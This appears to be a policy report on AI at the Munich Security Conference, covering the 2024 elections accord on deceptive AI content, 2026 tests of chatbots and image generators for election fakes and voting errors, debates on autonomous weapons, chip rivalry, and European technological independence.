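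The new letter was much more specific than the accord, with six requests for companies that make AI or editing tools and ten for platforms. Warner wanted the toolmakers to put prominent visible watermarks on everything their tools produced and to help journalists check suspicious files quickly. He asked platforms to screen uploads for provenance signals and to keep a public database of manipulated media that broke their rules. He also asked the companies to commit publicly to these measures, but the letter was no more binding than the accord.

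On 17 June, 24 civil society organisations sent technology executives an open letter, Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026). They asked companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord's measures for future elections and to publish information on how they carried them out. They also asked for extra safeguards from 90 days before the general election until officials had certified the results. According to the letter, several platforms had cut back their election programmes over the previous 18 months and were relying more on user-written notes than on professional fact-checkers.

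By October, Democrats in Congress were warning of "backsliding" on election security and calling for stronger safeguards against false voting information, foreign influence campaigns and deceptive AI content (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*). The next day, Warner told reporters about a "fairly testy letter" he had sent to 25 technology companies, probably as part of the same effort. "They have hugely failed at this," he said (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*).

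Warner, who was then running for re-election, accused the companies of breaking a promise to take down or clearly label AI election fakes. The accord contained no such promise, though much of the public thought the companies had made one.

No company appears to have publicly renewed the accord's commitments for 2026, and the open letter in June did not name any that had. Some companies made their own promises instead. WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI opened an Election Operations Center to monitor misinformation during the midterms and that Anthropic pledged to counter misinformation and guide voters. These separate pledges do not replace a joint one, because each company can set and change its own alone.

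### Labels, fake images and detection

The accord's technical plan depended on platforms recognising AI content from other companies' tools. Two tests in October 2025 suggested that they often did not. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video carrying Content Credentials to eight social networks, and only YouTube told users that it was artificial. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, posted more than 500 AI-made images and videos on several large platforms, which correctly labelled only about 30% of them. Both tests are over a year old, and neither was limited to election content. But they checked what users saw, which the companies' letters to Warner could not show.

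The Brennan Center tested AI tools between February and August 2026 and repeated some of the tests in October. Abdiaziz Ahmed, one of the researchers, described the results in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (2026). When tested on written conspiracy theories, all six chatbots declined to endorse false claims about elections, even under pressure, though they made some factual mistakes. Claude, for example, correctly rejected a claim about bribing an election worker but wrongly added that officials count ballots only when party observers are present.

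Every tool the researchers tested for images, audio and video produced some convincing false content, including a picture of a person stuffing a drop box with ballots, a government memo about millions of ineligible voters, and an invented raid on a voter registration drive. The tests showed that the tools could make such fakes, but not how often they would do so for ordinary users. The ballot-stuffing picture and the raid would arguably have fallen outside the accord's narrow definition even in 2024.

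When the researchers gave the fake images back to chatbots and asked whether the images were authentic, most chatbots answered incorrectly, sometimes about images they had made. California's AI Transparency Act then took effect in August, requiring companies to put provenance data in the images they generate and to offer free detection tools. *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law* (2026) reported little improvement in a later test because most chatbots did not check for the digital labels.

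The October tests of six image generators were also mostly discouraging. Ahmed and Doyle (2026), in *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever*, found real safety improvements at only one company. This was apparently OpenAI, because ChatGPT now answered the election fraud prompts with cartoons and no longer made the realistic fakes it had sometimes produced in the spring. Google's Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its pictures. Meta AI made a fake executive order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April, though it garbled some of the text. All three companies had signed the accord.

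### Wrong answers from chatbots

By 2026, voters could also be misled by a chatbot's mistaken answers to their questions. In a Pew survey that year, about half of American adults said they used chatbots. The accord did not address such mistakes because it covered only deliberate deception.

On 2 November 2026, the day before the midterms, NPR published McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), which reported on a test of seven AI services. The consultancy Dewey Square Group had asked them voters' questions for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the NPR report, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), 13.9% of the October answers on how to vote were wrong or outdated. In 5.9% of answers, the error could have led someone to miss a deadline, skip a required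 step or turn up on the wrong day.

Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers were wrong or out of date one time in three, Microsoft Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. In one answer, Claude gave registration deadlines for a Michigan congressional district that were later than the real ones. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that it had found similar results on the regular website.

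NPR tested five chatbots itself and got four to list candidates to vote for. Democracy Works reported in *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* that other researchers had found chatbots answered 34% of election questions incorrectly before Scotland's election in May 2026. The lower American error rate comes from different questions and a different election, so it does not show that chatbots improved between May and October.

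## Artificial intelligence and weapons on the conference agenda

The accord dealt with the use of AI to deceive voters. The conference had taken up AI as a possible weapon six years before the accord's launch, and participants have argued about military AI ever since. The conference later added chips, online speech and Europe's reliance on American technology to its agenda. Much of the detailed discussion of weapons has taken place at side events, while heads of government have more often discussed AI in terms of economic and political power.

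### The 2018 debate on autonomous weapons

On 15 February 2018, on the eve of the main programme, the conference held a public event on AI and modern conflict. A humanoid robot called Sophia introduced the panel and gave scripted answers to prepared questions. It also told one panellist that it was not a killer robot, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Munich Security Conference* (2018).

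That panellist was Mary Wareham, the campaign's coordinator. She discussed autonomous weapons with Estonian president Kersti Kaljulaid, former NATO secretary general Anders Fogh Rasmussen and Lieutenant General Ludwig Leinhos, the head of Germany's cyber command. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action.

Defense News' *AI warfare is coming and some global leaders say NATO isn't ready* (2018) reports that Rasmussen described three ways of dividing the work of an attack between people and machines. A person "in the loop" stays in charge of the attack, a person "on the loop" supervises the machine and can step in, and a person "out of the loop" orders the attack and leaves the rest to the machine. Rasmussen wanted a legally binding ban on lethal weapons that work without a human role. The boundaries between his categories are less clear in practice,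 because a supervisor with two seconds to stop an attack has very little control over it.

Kaljulaid estimated a 50% chance that an AI system capable of launching a lethal attack would exist by mid-century. She wanted international standards for such systems, a right to inspect, as with nuclear weapons, and a right to intervene when someone broke the standards. At a later session she suggested that the UN General Assembly vote on banning all military use of AI. Such a ban would go much further than Rasmussen's proposal, since armies also use AI for work such as navigation and logistics.

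Leinhos said that Germany did not intend to acquire fully autonomous weapons. Some observers took this as support for a ban, but the campaign declined to add Germany to its list of 22 countries that backed one. The statement did not commit Germany to outlawing the weapons, and Germany had not made clear how much human control it considered necessary.

Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, Google's parent company, told another session that AI was too error-prone to make life-and-death decisions or run command and control, but he did not support binding rules. His objection would weaken as the technology improved, whereas Wareham also thought it morally wrong to let a machine take a human life, however accurate it was.

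About 90 countries were already discussing autonomous weapons in Geneva under the UN's Convention on Conventional Weapons. The campaign considered those talks too slow and too modest. Wareham (2018) wrote that the United States, China, Israel, Russia, South Korea and Britain were still paying to develop more autonomous weapons.

### Nuclear stability and the protection of civilians

In February 2020, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute hosted a roundtable in Munich on AI and strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear-armed state sees an advantage in striking first. According to SIPRI, participants discussed how weaker nuclear powers could use AI to make up for inferior forces, while stronger ones might use it to reinforce their dominance and act more provocatively. AI could also make rivals' activities easier to see and reduce the risk of accidental nuclear use.

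Military AI is difficult to sort into stabilising and destabilising systems because the same system can have both effects. Software that finds mobile missile launchers in satellite images could reassure a government that its rival is not preparing an attack. But it could also show that government where to aim, and the rival might then fire early for fear of losing its launchers. The roundtable looked for ways to manage the balance between the two effects.

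On 14 February 2025, the Technical University of Munich's Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence (TUM IEAI) and the Amerikahaus, a cultural centre in Munich, held an official side event on AI and the protection of civilians. According to TUM IEAI (2025), Hichem Khadhraoui of the Center for Civilians in Conflict described how people in Ukraine encountered AI-enabled drones in daily life. The computer scientist Eirini Ntoutsi explained that developers train such systems on biased or outdated data and have to choose which goal to optimise. For instance, a targeting system tuned to miss as few fighters as possible will wrongly flag more civilians.

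The panellists differed on where rules should come from. Christoph Lütge, the institute's director, thought that the ethical frameworks for self-driving cars offered a model. The discussion raised an obvious weakness in this comparison, which is that people who encounter AI in a war often have no real choice about it. A civilian cannot opt out of a drone's search area the way a passenger can refuse to get into a driverless car. Vilas Dhar, who heads the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, doubted that this was the time for new frameworks and wanted people to work out military uses and morals in the field.

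### Ukraine and the case for faster adoption

The same two hosts organised another official side event, on deterrence and autonomy, on 13 February 2026. Lauren Kahn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology argued that AI complicates deterrence but does not make the existing theory obsolete. She was concerned about opaque systems, accidents and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily. David Barnes, a retired US Army brigadier general, questioned whether operators could still understand a situation and intervene, as Rasmussen's "on the loop" arrangement requires, when systems act at machine speed.

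Maryna Tymchenko of Blue Arrow Defense drew on experience from Ukraine, where she said AI helps with navigation and identifying targets but human operators still make the final decision to use force. According to TUM IEAI (2026), she reported strong resistance at the front to fully autonomous lethal weapons. Tymchenko works in business development, so she is not a neutral witness, though she had no obvious commercial reason to exaggerate soldiers' distrust of automation.

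She also warned that adversaries might not accept the same ethical limits. This is one of the strongest arguments for moving faster, because an army that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. Jamming adds to the pressure, since a drone that loses its radio link can continue its attack only if its own software guides it.

Another official side event that year, "Innovation Under Fire", covered how quickly Ukraine had brought new technology into combat and what NATO could learn from it. Dmitri Alperovitch led the discussion with Andrey Liscovich, founder of the Ukrainian Defense Fund, and Greta Tuckute, a NATO representative from Lithuania, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Key Engagements at the 62nd Annual Munich Security Conference*. Ukraine's example is good evidence that armed forces can adopt technology much faster than they usually do in peacetime. It is weaker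 evidence for removing human control, since, according to Tymchenko, Ukrainians kept that control while adapting quickly.

In 2018, a former head of NATO called from the stage for a ban on autonomous weapons, but by 2026 support for one had become hard to find. In CircleID's *Munich Cybersecurity Conference 2026* (2026), Wolfgang Kleinwächter, an emeritus professor who writes on internet governance, recalled many speakers describing Ukraine as a test bed for drones and killer robots. He wrote that nobody mentioned the UN negotiations on autonomous weapons or the UN secretary-general's call for a binding treaty. That is probably an overstatement, because the Federal Foreign Office (2026) counted at least 270 side events and Kleinwächter cannot have heard them all.

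Kleinwächter compared the AI arms race with the nuclear one, in which serious negotiations began only after the Cuban missile crisis. Several speakers at the side event on deterrence were skeptical of that comparison. AI has many commercial uses and scattered suppliers, and compliance with any limits would be difficult to verify. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that requires human approval may look identical to one that does not, and its owner can change the software after the inspector leaves. Kaljulaid's plan for inspections would face the same problem.

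### Chips and the contest with China

Participants in Munich also discussed the computer chips that AI systems run on. The official agenda of the Munich Security Conference (2022) included an invitation-only roundtable on semiconductor supply chains, subtitled "Mutually Assured Production?". It was scheduled for the same hour as a roundtable on NATO's nuclear posture.

The Munich Security Report, which the conference publishes before each annual meeting, covered the same subject in 2023. Schütte's chapter in that report, *My Way or No Highway*, described American chip policy as a new form of economic warfare. In August 2022 Congress approved $52.7 billion to reduce dependence on foreign chip producers. That October the Biden administration restricted exports of advanced semiconductors to China. Earlier sanctions had targeted individual companies such as Huawei, but the new restrictions covered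 a whole technology. Schütte concluded that the United States and China were already well on the way to separating their technology sectors.

AI was not prominent at the February 2023 meeting. The Munich Security Conference's *Annual Report 2023* lists the Indo-Pacific, the Sahel, climate, food and nuclear proliferation among the meeting's main subjects, but not AI. The conference took up technology in smaller events, including a roundtable in Brussels in September. Participants there broadly agreed that Europe and the United States were in a strategic technology rivalry with China, but they agreed less about regulation. Europeans feared that unregulated technology would expose people to harmful content and misuse of their data, while Americans feared that European rules would hurt their companies. The event ended with a dinner on the technological lessons of the war in Ukraine.

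The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Report 2024* (2024), published just before the accord, devoted part of its technology chapter to AI. The report argued that governments had begun to worry more about gaining less than their rivals than about whether they gained at all. In technology, according to the report, China, the United States and others accept economic losses to try to dominate chips and AI. The chapter's figures on the chip supply chain show why neither China nor the United States can easily do without the other.

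| Stage of production | Who controls it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | China | 80% of gallium, 60% of germanium |
| Core intellectual property for designs | United States and United Kingdom | 90% |
| Design software for cutting-edge chips | United States | 100% |
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, Netherlands | 100% |
| Manufacturing | TSMC, Taiwan, and Samsung, South Korea | 100% together |
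| Assembly, testing and packaging | China and Taiwan | 28% and 23% of facilities |

The figure for manufacturing can only refer to the most advanced chips, since China and the United States both make many others.

The researchers could not tell who was ahead in AI. Chinese institutions produced 40% of journal articles on AI in 2021 and American ones 10%. But investors funded 542 new AI companies in the United States in 2022, compared with 160 in China and 293 in the EU and Britain combined. Neither measure shows the quality of the resulting systems, and both largely predate the boom in chatbots. The researchers expected American export controls to slow China down.

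The Munich Security Conference chapter also warned that governments trying to win the AI race might neglect its dangers. Reported AI incidents and controversies had risen from 10 in 2012 to 260 in 2021, though part of that increase may reflect closer attention. The chapter warned that AI in a weapon could behave unpredictably, and that it would be unclear who was responsible for a war crime involving such a weapon. It also cited war games in which swarms of AI-powered drones proved essential to defending Taiwan. A government that believes those war games will not want to give up the drones, despite these risks. The chapter expressed hope that rivals could still cooperate on regulation, and noted that China, the EU and the United States had all endorsed the Bletchley Park declaration on AI risks in November 2023.

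By contrast, the 2026 report, *Under Destruction* (Bunde, Eisentraut and colleagues, 2026), has no technology chapter. It concentrates on the American retreat from the post-war order and its effects on Europe, the Indo-Pacific, trade and development aid. It also accuses China of increasingly using economic chokepoints as weapons.

That February, participants in a Munich conference roundtable called "Sync or Sink" urged allied countries to diversify their sources of critical minerals. In a New York Times debate there, Alperovitch and other speakers considered whether democracies or authoritarian governments were better placed to win the AI race.

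### Where AI ranks among public fears

The Munich Security Conference's *Munich Security Index 2026* (2026) draws on a survey of 11,099 adults, about a thousand in each of the G7 countries and in Brazil, China, India and South Africa. Between 5 and 25 November 2025, pollsters asked them online about 32 risks, including "autonomous robots/artificial intelligence".

For each risk, respondents judged how great it was, how soon it might arrive, how much damage it would do, whether it would grow in the next year and how well prepared their country was. The pollsters convert the average answer to each question to a scale from 0 to 10, reversing the one for preparedness so that feeling unprepared raises the score. They then add the five numbers and double the total to get a score out of 100.

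AI ranked 17th in the G7 countries, up 12 places since 2021, and 18th in the other four, up five. Concern has therefore grown relative to other risks, but AI remains in the middle of the list. Cyberattacks, economic crisis and enemy disinformation ranked highest in the G7. The ranking is a poor guide to what people fear AI will do, because respondents worried about deepfakes might well have counted them as disinformation, and the AI question also combines robots with software. The researchers advise caution about the Chinese results, since people in autocracies may not feel free to answer honestly.

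### Vance and the dispute over online speech

On 14 February 2025, almost a year after the accord's launch, US Vice President JD Vance spoke on the conference's main stage. He said he worried less about external dangers to Europe than about "the threat from within". He attacked how European governments police disinformation and accused them of shutting down media and elections and excluding people from politics. Romania had annulled a presidential election two months earlier. Vance argued that no democracy could survive telling millions of voters that their concerns were not worth considering.

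Boris Pistorius, the German defence minister, replied from the same stage that day. He said that democracy needed the means to resist "extremists who want to destroy it", and that he was proud to live in a Europe that defended democracy. Germany's president, Frank-Walter Steinmeier, also told the conference that the new American administration had no regard for established rules.

Vance and Pistorius both claimed to be defending voters. Pistorius argued that a state protects people's ability to choose when it acts against extremists and foreign manipulation, while Vance argued that officials take that choice away when they decide which speech is dangerous. American judges expressed a worry related to Vance's when they struck down state laws on deepfakes. But Vance said little to help a government facing a covert foreign campaign, the problem European officials thought they were addressing.

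The speech also changed the technology companies' position. At the accord's launch in 2024, a European commissioner and a senior American senator had encouraged them to act against deceptive content. A year later, an American platform that removed posts to comply with European law could expect criticism from its own government. According to Bunde and colleagues, most European governments now see American interference with rules such as the Digital Services Act as an attack on their sovereignty.

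Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, was friendlier in 2026 and received a standing ovation, but Kleinwächter thought only the tone had changed. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said at the same meeting that the MAGA agenda was not Europe's. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's commissioner for technology, insisted that the Commission's plan to simplify its digital laws was not deregulation.

### Technological independence and misuse in 2026

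European leaders at the 2026 meeting increasingly treated dependence on American technology as a security problem. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wanted Europe to rely less on outside powers for digital technology, defence and energy. British Prime Minister Keir Starmer called for greater self-reliance in defence, industry and technology, and French President Emmanuel Macron called for a "Europe First" approach to industries including AI.

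These summaries come from *Munich in the Age of AI* (Xiao, 2026). Xiao Qian, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, contrasts the 2026 meeting with that of 2024, when the Biden administration was promoting transatlantic cooperation on AI safety. In 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its institute a few months later. Xiao describes the British change as quiet, but Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced it in Munich on the day of Vance's speech.

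Xiao's explanation for Europe's shift is broadly persuasive. European companies depend on American firms for advanced chips, cloud services and large AI models, and Vance's speech made that dependence look riskier. As a Chinese analyst, Xiao may have reason to emphasise the distance between Europe and Washington, but accepts that Europe wants to reduce its dependence on the United States without ending cooperation.

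Independence will be difficult to achieve. In January 2026, the European Parliament asked the Commission to find ways to reduce reliance on foreign chips, cloud services, software and AI, but its resolution is not binding. American companies also remained part of the discussion about protecting Europe. Microsoft and GZERO Media (2026) organised a panel on digital sabotage and AI on the sidelines of the conference, where Microsoft's Brad Smith, who had presented the accord two years earlier, was due to appear.

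At other side events, experts focused on terrorists, criminals and other non-state groups. *AI Side Events at the Munich Security Conference* (Jiang, 2026) reported that European and American participants feared such groups would use advanced AI to carry out cyberattacks or help make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, and that they were especially worried about open models.

Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University in Shanghai, conceded that some Chinese developers had released models without public safety evaluations, which put Chinese participants at a disadvantage in these debates. Yet some European experts wanted closer contact with China to understand how quickly its AI was advancing.

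The experts proposed direct lines between governments for AI emergencies and ways for companies to share information about dangerous incidents. Rivals could benefit from these even without trusting each other, since a terrorist attack using an open model could hit any of them. But participants had not settled who would lead a crisis response, which incidents companies would have to disclose, to whom, or how quickly.
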